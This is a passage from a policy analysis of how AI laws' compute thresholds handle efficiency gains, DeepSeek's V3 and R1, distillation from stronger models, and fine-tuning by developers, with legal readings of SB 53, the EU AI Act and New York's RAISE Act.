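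All these calculations assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues dispute this. They compared LSTMs with transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. A transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower loss, which takes more training. Extending the trend to typical training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Much of what looks like steady invention may be the growing benefit of one old invention, the transformer, as training runs get bigger.

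This makes any single rate of efficiency gain hard to interpret. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage and no annual gain when measured against an ordinary transformer. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a highly promising metric for regulation, but a regulator would first have to choose the reference method, and that choice could determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

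Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for large runs are long extrapolations. The figures suggest that a university laboratory gains less from new algorithms than a big company does. Even if that is right, it offers the drafters of thresholds limited reassurance, because a developer that can train a model with 10^24 or 10^25 operations is already working at a very large scale and probably gets most of the benefit while staying below the American threshold.

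### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

V3 is the best-documented example of a highly capable model trained below the thresholds. According to DeepSeek (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. Another expert in each of these layers processes every token.

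A mixture-of-experts model can fail if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the others then learn very little. Developers usually add a penalty to the training objective to spread the work evenly, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias that affected how often the router chose it. After every training step, the program lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead and did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers.

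The company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives its pre-training compute as

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26 and a third of the European threshold of 10^25. The later stages of training added less than 5 per cent to the chip time, too little to change the result. A version that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken about 6 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the European threshold but still below the American one.

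DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for training V3 attracted more attention than the number of operations. The company reached it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Of that total, $5.328 million was for pre-training, $238,000 for extending the model to handle longer documents, and $10,000 for post-training. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them and finished pre-training in less than two months.

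The $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek excludes its earlier research and its test runs of different designs and datasets, and because the figure is based on the rental price of chips, it also leaves out salaries. The missing costs are probably large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI as well as the American leaders. The figure therefore does not show that a newcomer could build V3 for $5.6 million. It is a better guide to the model's legal position, because SB 53 also does not count a developer's failed experiments towards the threshold.

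DeepSeek's V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed so few operations, a kind of saving that a compute threshold cannot detect. The price per operation was not unusually low. At the price DeepSeek reported for pre-training, 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million, slightly more than the $140 million that ordinary assumptions give for an American developer.

In DeepSeek's own results, V3 beat two leading American models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on most tests, including competition mathematics. It scored between them on some others, including GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V3 scored 59.1 per cent, GPT-4o 49.9 and Claude 65.0. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software faults, V3 scored 42.0 per cent, GPT-4o 38.8 and Claude 50.8. V3 did worse than both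 at recalling facts in English.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It made the model by training V3 further, using reinforcement learning, to reason at length before answering. The company later said this extra training cost $294,000. Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10^24 operations, still less than half the European threshold.

The natural comparison for R1 is OpenAI's o1, the first widely available reasoning model, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 for o1, and 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 75.7 for o1. Epoch AI estimates that training o1 took about 4 × 10^25 operations, ten times as many as R1, but calls this a speculative guess. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and added relatively little further training.

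DeepSeek published these scores for V3 and R1 itself, and a developer can choose the tests and settings that suit its models. But R1 also ranked third overall soon after its release on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Voters reward clear and pleasant answers to everyday questions, so the ranking is useful evidence of general quality but poor evidence of danger. None of these results shows how much V3 or R1 could help someone build a weapon. American developers have also accused DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs. If it did, its reported total leaves out some of the compute behind its results.

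### A broken threshold or an expected step?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the company Cohere, criticised compute thresholds several months before V3 appeared. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly, so laws with a fixed compute threshold are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). V3 and R1 look like strong evidence for her view, because a regulator who knew only their training compute would have placed them far behind models that they roughly equalled.

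The evidence is stronger against the European threshold than the American one. If Epoch AI's guess is right, o1 was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so R1 had caught up with a model that the American threshold would also have missed. The drafters of that threshold were aiming at a later generation of models, and R1 could not show whether efficient developers would match those as well. By the same estimates, o1 used four times the European threshold of 10^25 operations and R1 used 40 percent of it, although their scores were similar. The European Commission could still have designated R1 individually.

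Other researchers expected thresholds to lose precision but did not think this made them useless. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which appeared ten months before V3, predicts that progress in hardware and software will gradually erode many forms of compute-based regulation. On this view, V3 continued an existing trend. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. V3 followed 21 months later with about a sixth as much, a fall by a factor of just under three per year. V3 was also clearly the better model, so the compute needed for a given level of capability fell faster than that, but the rate may still have been within the range that researchers had already estimated.

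R1 fits the trend less neatly, because a tenfold saving within a few months of o1's preview would be faster than any rate in the table. But the figure for o1 is a guess, since OpenAI keeps its compute secret, and OpenAI was trying to build a new kind of model rather than minimize compute. A single pair of models is also weak evidence of a general rate.

V3 poses a bigger problem for a fixed threshold if it was an ordinary step on a trend than if it was an outlier. A regulator could handle one unusual model as a special case, but if there is a trend, more developers will produce more such models every year, and they won't need teams as talented as DeepSeek's.

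More efficient algorithms still leave the laws with models to regulate. DeepSeek published its methods, and a company with a hundred times the budget can use them in a much bigger training run. As long as the leading developers keep spending more, the number of models above the threshold will grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The paper warns that a fixed threshold will eventually cover too many models for regulators to supervise. Such a threshold can cover a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional while missing newer ones that are just as capable.

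### Does a bigger budget still buy a lead?

A defender of thresholds can accept all this and still argue that the most dangerous model at any moment will be one of the most expensive. Epoch AI argues that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot catch up. The leaders can run more experiments, which is how developers discover better methods. They also pay higher salaries, and some methods work better at the scale only they can afford. Smaller developers can copy the leaders, but the leaders can copy them too, especially when the smaller developers publish their models. Even a developer that understood a rival's breakthrough on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving.

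Epoch AI thinks that training on a stronger model's outputs could shrink a tenfold gap severalfold, but probably not close it. It admits that the evidence is limited and that a big discovery could prove the conclusion wrong.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach a more surprising conclusion. They argue that the advantage of a bigger budget first grows and then shrinks, even if the bigger budget keeps growing for ever. In their model, two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. One spends $1,000 on every new training run. The other increases its spending by about 3.6 times a year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms, so the effective compute of the small developer grows by 3.9 times a year and that of the large one by 14 times. The loss of each follows a simple scaling law:

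L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

The large developer pulls ahead at first, and the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. The difference then shrinks because the large developer is close to the minimum loss of 1.7, while the small one is still improving quickly. After ten years it is about 0.09, even though the large developer now spends $336 million on a run and the small one still spends $1,000. After twenty years it is about 0.01. If loss falls more slowly with compute, as the older OpenAI scaling law implies, the peak comes after about a decade.

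A developer that spent $1,000 on a training run would never come near 10^26 operations. If the paper's model is right, systems almost as good as the best will eventually be trained with far less compute than any threshold a legislature might choose. But that result depends on both developers gaining equally from better algorithms, and the later experiments with LSTMs and transformers, which Gundlach also led, suggest that large training runs gain more. The real-world data in the paper are mixed. On a difficult general-knowledge test, models that were cheap to use had closed much of the gap with the best models. For models that were cheap to train, which are the ones that matter here, the gap seemed constant or growing, though the paper describes those data as inconclusive.

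A small difference in loss may also correspond to a large difference in ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, shows that the gap between low-compute and high-compute models depends on how one measures performance. In its example, two software engineers use AI models to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as many short tasks as possible to succeed. Success cannot exceed 100 per cent, so low-compute models eventually come close to high-compute ones. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task. That measure has no upper limit, so high-compute models can stay ahead for ever.

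Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, as long as performance never gets worse as compute increases. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That is extremely slow, and many measures of ability grow faster.

The same two models can look almost equal or far apart, depending on the length of the task. Suppose a cheap model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and an expensive one 99.9 per cent. On a test of single steps, they score almost the same. On a task that needs 100 correct steps in a row, the cheap model succeeds about 37 per cent of the time and the expensive one about 90 per cent. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so a developer with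 a small budget would struggle to close such a gap by spending more.

This distinction matters for the harms that SB 53 lists. An autonomous cyberattack may involve many steps against defenders who have good AI models too. The best-funded developers may keep a real lead there, in which case a threshold that covers only them would cover the worst danger. Expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon is closer to a fixed standard. Once a model's advice is good enough, the fact that a more expensive model could give better advice makes little difference to the victims. The leaders' advantage therefore doesn't justify the threshold for these weapons, because a model below it can be dangerous even if it is far behind the best.

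Even then, a threshold can provide time to prepare. *AI* (2026), a short brief on the meek-models paper from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, suggests that governments could regulate the largest companies while they still have a clear lead. Those companies would learn how to make powerful models safe before such models became common. Later, governments might have to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well as computing power. On the estimates above, the head start would be seven months to two years for an ability that first appears at ten times the threshold. It would protect the public only if later developers adopted the same precautions, which SB 53 would not require.

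## How does distillation keep a capable model below the line?

A developer can also keep its own training run small by distilling a model that someone else built. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Training the teacher may have taken a huge amount of compute, but no frontier AI law clearly adds that compute to the student's total.

### Learning from probabilities and from text

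In ordinary pre-training, the text gives one correct token at each position, such as "antibiotics" after "The doctor prescribed". A teacher can supply a fuller answer, because a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. It might give "antibiotics" 30 per cent, "rest" 10 per cent and "gravel" almost nothing. In the original form of distillation, the program trains the student to match all these probabilities by minimising

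L = −Σ p_T(v) × ln p_S(v)

p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. From this one position, the student learns that "rest" was a reasonable continuation and "gravel" was not. Learning this without the teacher's probabilities would take many sentences.

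This method requires the teacher's probabilities, so the developer normally has to own the teacher or be able to download its weights. The other form of distillation needs only text. The developer sends the teacher questions, collects the answers and trains the student on them as it would on any other text. The student learns less from each token, but any paying customer of a chatbot can do it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

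Both forms of distillation are routine. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a much larger model called Behemoth, according to an article Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distilling its models.

### What it saves

The standard early example is DistilBERT, a 2019 copy of Google's language model BERT. It had 40 per cent fewer parameters than BERT, kept 97 per cent of its performance and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. The 3 per cent excludes the compute for BERT's own training, which DistilBERT depended on.

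*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects later cases. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. MiniMA, a student of one of Meta's Llama 2 models, took a fiftieth of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that distillation and similar techniques can cut compute by up to about a factor of ten. This estimate is loose because it is partly based on how much smaller the students were than their teachers, and a smaller student is not always as good. Pistillo and Villalobos also note that the experiments were not designed to measure compute savings.

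DeepSeek's R1 provides a more recent and more direct comparison. In January 2025 the company used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions to problems, and trained several smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One of these, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, then scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition, not far below R1's 79.8. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model to reason using reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, it scored 47.0 per cent.

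The extra training took very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/4,500 of what Alibaba had used to pre-train the model. Later in 2025, Alibaba reported a similar comparison for a model with 8 billion parameters. Distillation on a larger model's probabilities took 1,800 chip-hours and brought the AIME score to 74.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920 chip-hours and reached 67.6 per cent. Distillation used about a tenth of the chip-hours, but only in the last stage of training, and both student models still needed an ordinary pre-training run first.

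### Where it stops working

A student needs enough parameters to hold what it learns. The smallest of DeepSeek's students, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 per cent on the AIME after training on the same examples. Skills also transfer unevenly. The 32-billion-parameter student was 7 points behind R1 in mathematics but 9 points behind on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, perhaps because those depend more on stored knowledge. A student also learns little about subjects the teacher was never asked about or refused to answer questions on. This could matter for weapons, since training on millions of coding sessions makes a student better at programming, and perhaps at hacking, but not necessarily at chemistry.

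The student's developer also needs access to a teacher. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk copying. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Anthropic claims early evidence shows that copiers can collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

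These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. The hidden reasoning matters less in programming, because a customer can see the code a model writes and the commands it runs, and can check whether the result works.

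### One student, three totals

Suppose a developer trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula this takes

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

One trillion of those tokens came from a teacher with 500 billion active parameters. Writing a token takes only about two operations per active parameter, because the teacher isn't learning anything, so the teacher's text cost

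2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP

Training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the American threshold. The student's compute total under a given law depends on which of these three figures the law includes.

| What the law counts | Student's total | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US)? | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No | SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act bill, and formerly Executive Order 14110 |
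| Also the writing of synthetic data | 4.6 × 10^24 | No | No | EU AI Act |
| Also the teacher's training | about 2.05 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No current law |

The American position follows from how the laws define training compute. The 2026 amendment to New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same definition as SB 53 and mentions neither synthetic data nor a teacher model. A regulator could argue that a teacher supplying probabilities during the training run is part of that run, but nothing in the definition supports adding the compute used to train the teacher months earlier.

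The EU includes synthetic data because of Recital 111 of the AI Act, one of the introductory passages that guide how courts read the law. The recital counts computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The difference is too small to matter in this case, but the total would exceed 10^25 if the teacher had written more than about 6.4 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens.

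Distillation on probabilities could also take the student over the European threshold. The teacher would have to process all 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^25 operations, more than five times as many as training the student. If the recital's general wording covers this work, the total would be about 2.4 × 10^25, well above the European threshold but only about a quarter of the American one. The developers of two equally capable students could therefore have different duties in Europe, depending on whether their student learned from probabilities or text.

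The same general wording might cover the training of a teacher that a company built only to produce students, though the argument is much weaker for a teacher that already existed for other purposes. Pistillo and Villalobos, however, read the Act as not dealing with distillation at all. If the compute count falls below the threshold, the European Commission can still designate the student individually.

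Counting the teacher's training compute would close the gap in theory, but it would make compute a much less convenient measure. A developer that buys answers from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't know the teacher's size or training compute, which those companies keep secret. Even the European rule has this problem, because the compute needed to generate a token depends on the teacher's size. There is also no obvious place to stop counting, since the teacher may have had its own teacher, one large training run would count towards every student, and a lot of recent text on the web comes from language models.

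Pistillo and Villalobos propose two simpler rules. One would cover a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold. This would cover the student in the example, and a regulator would need to know only which teacher the developer used and whether it was covered. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The student would then be covered only in the EU.

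A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student models distilled from it. SB 53 partly addresses this because its duties on internal use would apply to the teacher, but the developer could still sell the students without a transparency report.

Meta's Llama 4 shows that a company could end up in this position without intending to avoid the law. Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025 but did not release it alongside its students. Meta's published figures imply about 5 × 10^25 training operations for Behemoth, which is above the European threshold, and about 2 × 10^24 for Maverick, one of the students, in its own training run.

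### New York's deleted clause

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models based on their origin instead of their total training compute. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also included any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the new model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The act defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

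This clause came close to the first rule that Pistillo and Villalobos propose, but its $5 million minimum would have excluded many student models. They put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million. At that price, the student in the example costs $3.6 million, so the clause would not have covered it. On H100 chips rented in 2025, 10^26 operations cost $140 million, which puts the student at almost exactly $5 million. A slightly lower chip price or shorter training run would have taken it below the minimum. The cost of generating the teacher's trillion tokens would not have counted, because the bill defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run.

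The minimum would also have grown weaker every year as compute got cheaper. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations. If chips became twice as cost-effective, it would buy 10^25. Student models like DeepSeek's would have fallen far below the minimum. If the "final training run" of such a model is the extra training on the teacher's examples, its compute cost was probably a few thousand dollars.

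The bill's definition of "large developer" narrowed the clause further, because the bill's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling its first model from Claude would have had no duties, even though its model counted as a frontier model. The clause would mainly have covered the more expensive distilled models of companies that were already subject to the law, which was still useful because SB 53 leaves those models out.

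The amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the whole article and replaced it with a version that does not mention distillation. The December text, which contained the distillation clause, was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, about 19 March, only about a week before Hochul signed the amendment.

The distillation clause seems to have disappeared from New York's law because California's had nothing like it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. Assemblymember Alex Bores, its sponsor, then negotiated a compromise that kept some of New York's provisions but took the definition of covered models from California. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes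 that definition as nearly verbatim, and Morrison Foerster suggests that the closer match may make it easier for developers to comply in several states. None of the three reports any objection to the distillation clause itself.

Few people outside the negotiations could have noticed this at first. The text of the amendments was not yet public after the signing, so Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2025) still described the clause as part of the act in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*. They also reported that some safety advocates thought the changes as a whole had weakened the law considerably.

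### Copying from American models

Within months of the deletion, distillation had become a diplomatic issue. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at about the same time.

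*Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent two US senators a letter in June saying that operators linked to Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic published a longer account on 10 September, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven Chinese developers named in it. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, a figure that overlaps with the one in the June letter. Every request contained the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to fine-tune versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

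The report accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of a different method: passing some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. It says Moonshot's customers saw Claude's answers and thought they came from Moonshot's Kimi models. For DeepSeek, Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days.

Two days before that report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, five of them also on Anthropic's list. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the agencies said in their alert that the companies had systematically mined American models since 2024.

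Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* reports that Alibaba denied wrongdoing after the June letter and that nobody had independently verified the accusations. China's state-run Global Times published a different defence in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In it, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, says that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was among the companies that Anthropic named in September.

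Anthropic has an interest here too, because it competes with these companies. Its *2028 AI leadership* urges policymakers to disrupt Chinese distillation so that democracies keep their lead. But the American agencies' alert makes it hard to dismiss the accusations as one company's lobbying. Tian's point about ordinary practice is also correct but limited. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The dispute is about permission and fake accounts, which don't affect a compute threshold. A student model's training compute is counted the same way under the law whether its developer stole the answers it was trained on or paid for them.

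Even the largest alleged campaign would add little to that total under the European rule. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, and Claude had 500 billion active parameters (Anthropic does not publish the number), generating the answers would have taken about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 3 per cent of the European threshold. The campaign produced almost 200 times as many examples, though, as DeepSeek used for its R1 student models.

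It is harder to establish how much the copying helped. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, examined the February accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thinks concentrating on one skill can produce very large gains in it, but judges the actual effect of those campaigns "very mixed". Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, is more sceptical. He writes that text from a leading model is an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Both wrote before Anthropic published its September figures, so neither could account for the largest campaign.

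The most specific estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, whose reasoning ChinaTalk describes. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. From limited evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1's students, the institute estimates that unauthorised distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. This fits Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk suspects the true lead is about two months longer, because American companies use their best models internally before releasing them. It also thinks Chinese developers gain a little more than 6.5 months from following the leaders in all ways combined, including through cheaper datasets and published ideas.

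Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 model is comparable to Anthropic's Claude Fable, and the White House says Moonshot trained K3 partly on data taken from American laboratories. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint American and British assessment put K3 nearer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. If the White House is right about the data, K3 is a rough example of a student model that comes close to its teachers but does not equal them in cyber capabilities, one of the areas that worry lawmakers most.

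The institute's estimate also implies a reduction in compute. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months and each month takes the same proportional increase, 6.5 months corresponds to a factor of four. A capability that would otherwise take 4 × 10^26 operations would need only about 10^26. This is less than the tenfold reduction that Pistillo and Villalobos give as an upper limit, as expected for an average over whole companies. Multiplying it by the yearly rates of catch-up progress would double-count some of the gain, because those rates already include later developers' use of earlier models' text.

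## Do fine-tuning and extra computation at use escape the count?

A developer can improve an existing model without another full training run by fine-tuning it or letting it compute for longer when it answers. SB 53 counts a developer's own fine-tuning, so a company can't stay below 10^26 operations by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. The rule is much less clear when one company fine-tunes another's model. Short training runs can add a lot of capability while leaving the total far below the threshold. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act counts the computation a model does when it answers.

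### One developer, several training runs

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), includes in the compute count any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, sells it for a year and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company now has a frontier model.

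The company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the second run. If it always planned both runs, it was one from the start, because the definition covers anyone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the improved version, but the law still does not cover the version it sold for a year.

Earlier American rules were looser. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold, and Pistillo and Villalobos read SB 1047 as counting it only if the starting model was already above 10^26. On that reading, the company in the example would have fallen outside the threshold.

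SB 53's count starts again when a developer trains a new model from scratch. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, discards it, and trains a better one with another 9 × 10^25 has used 1.8 × 10^26 in all, but still has no frontier model. The count also seems to apply to each version separately. If the company makes a coding version and a medical version of the same model, using 8 × 10^24 operations for each, each version's total is 9.8 × 10^25. Adding all three runs together would give 1.06 × 10^26, but the definition doesn't clearly require that.

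The answer may be different in Europe, where the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider later does to a model as part of the same model, whether before or after release. Two versions of one model might therefore share a single compute total. However, Recital 111 of the AI Act refers only to work done before deployment, so a provider could argue that later training doesn't count. The guidelines tell providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's life and to notify the Commission if the total will cross 10^25. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether later training counts.

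The guidelines also accept estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, for a model that took as many as 1.17 × 10^25.

### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights, and an unrelated company downloads them and adds 2 × 10^25 operations of its own. SB 53 can be read in two ways in this case.

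On the narrow reading, neither company has any duties. A frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither company meets that definition. There could then be a frontier model without a frontier developer, because the definition of a frontier model requires only that it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and does not mention who trained it.

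On the broad reading, the first company's 9 × 10^25 operations count toward the second company's total. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, and these include "the original training run", whoever carried it out. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's short summary for clients, describes the count as including modifications "applied to the model" and omits the words "the developer". That wording would fit the broad reading, but it is weak evidence of what a court would decide.

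Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that both readings have awkward results. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If it fine-tuned a large enough one for customer service, the broad reading could make it a frontier developer, and its revenue would make it subject to the heavier duties too. Under the narrow reading, companies such as Cursor, which sells a programming tool, and Harvey, which sells an AI tool for lawyers, could fine-tune open-weight models and offer products close to the frontier without any duties under the act.

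The narrow reading seems closer to the text, since "the person has used" is a strange way to describe computation that somebody else paid for. It also fits the Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

If the narrow reading is right, two companies with the same owner might be able to divide the work between them. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue to determine whether a developer is large, but it has no matching rule for compute. A court might reject a split made only to avoid the law.

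The same gap appears when the original model is well above the threshold. Suppose a frontier developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a small company removes the model's safeguards and releases the altered version. The original developer has to report on the version it released, but not on the altered one. The small company has to report only if the broad reading is correct.

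### How much modification should matter?

Legislators and researchers have suggested several ways to separate minor changes from major ones. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines say that few modifications currently reach a third.

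The Commission chose a proportion because training a bigger model on the same data takes more operations, so a fixed number would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

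A company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model past the one-third mark takes on the full duties for such models. If the original model was below 10^25, those duties depend on the total compute, which the guidelines define more clearly than SB 53 does. The total includes the compute used to train any weights the developer reuses, but not the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation.

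Even so, a modified model can exceed the European threshold without any company being responsible for it. If the original took 8 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is above the threshold, but the addition is only 31 per cent of the original, less than the one-third that indicates a significant change. The second company would normally not be a provider, and the first is not responsible for what the second did. The Commission could still treat the second company as a provider, because the one-third figure is only an indication. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, says the decision needs case-by-case assessment.

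SB 1047 set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the final bill also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. Zvi explains in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that under an earlier version, a company that changed a model using more than 25 per cent of the original compute would have become responsible for it, and below that level the original developer would have stayed responsible. The fixed threshold equals 30 per cent of the compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations but only 3 per cent for one trained with 10^27, so it would have become proportionally stricter as models grew.

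Pistillo and Villalobos propose that fine-tuning should count towards the total once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, in one run or several. They derive this from the experiments behind Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, in which the measured loss varied by about 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that extra training has improved a model, they look for a fall in loss of about 2 per cent. They assume that loss is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is the training compute, so compute has to grow by a factor of

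0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15. They want a minimum because most fine-tuning uses less than 1 per cent of the original compute and is far too common to track. At the end of 2024 the model-sharing website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone.

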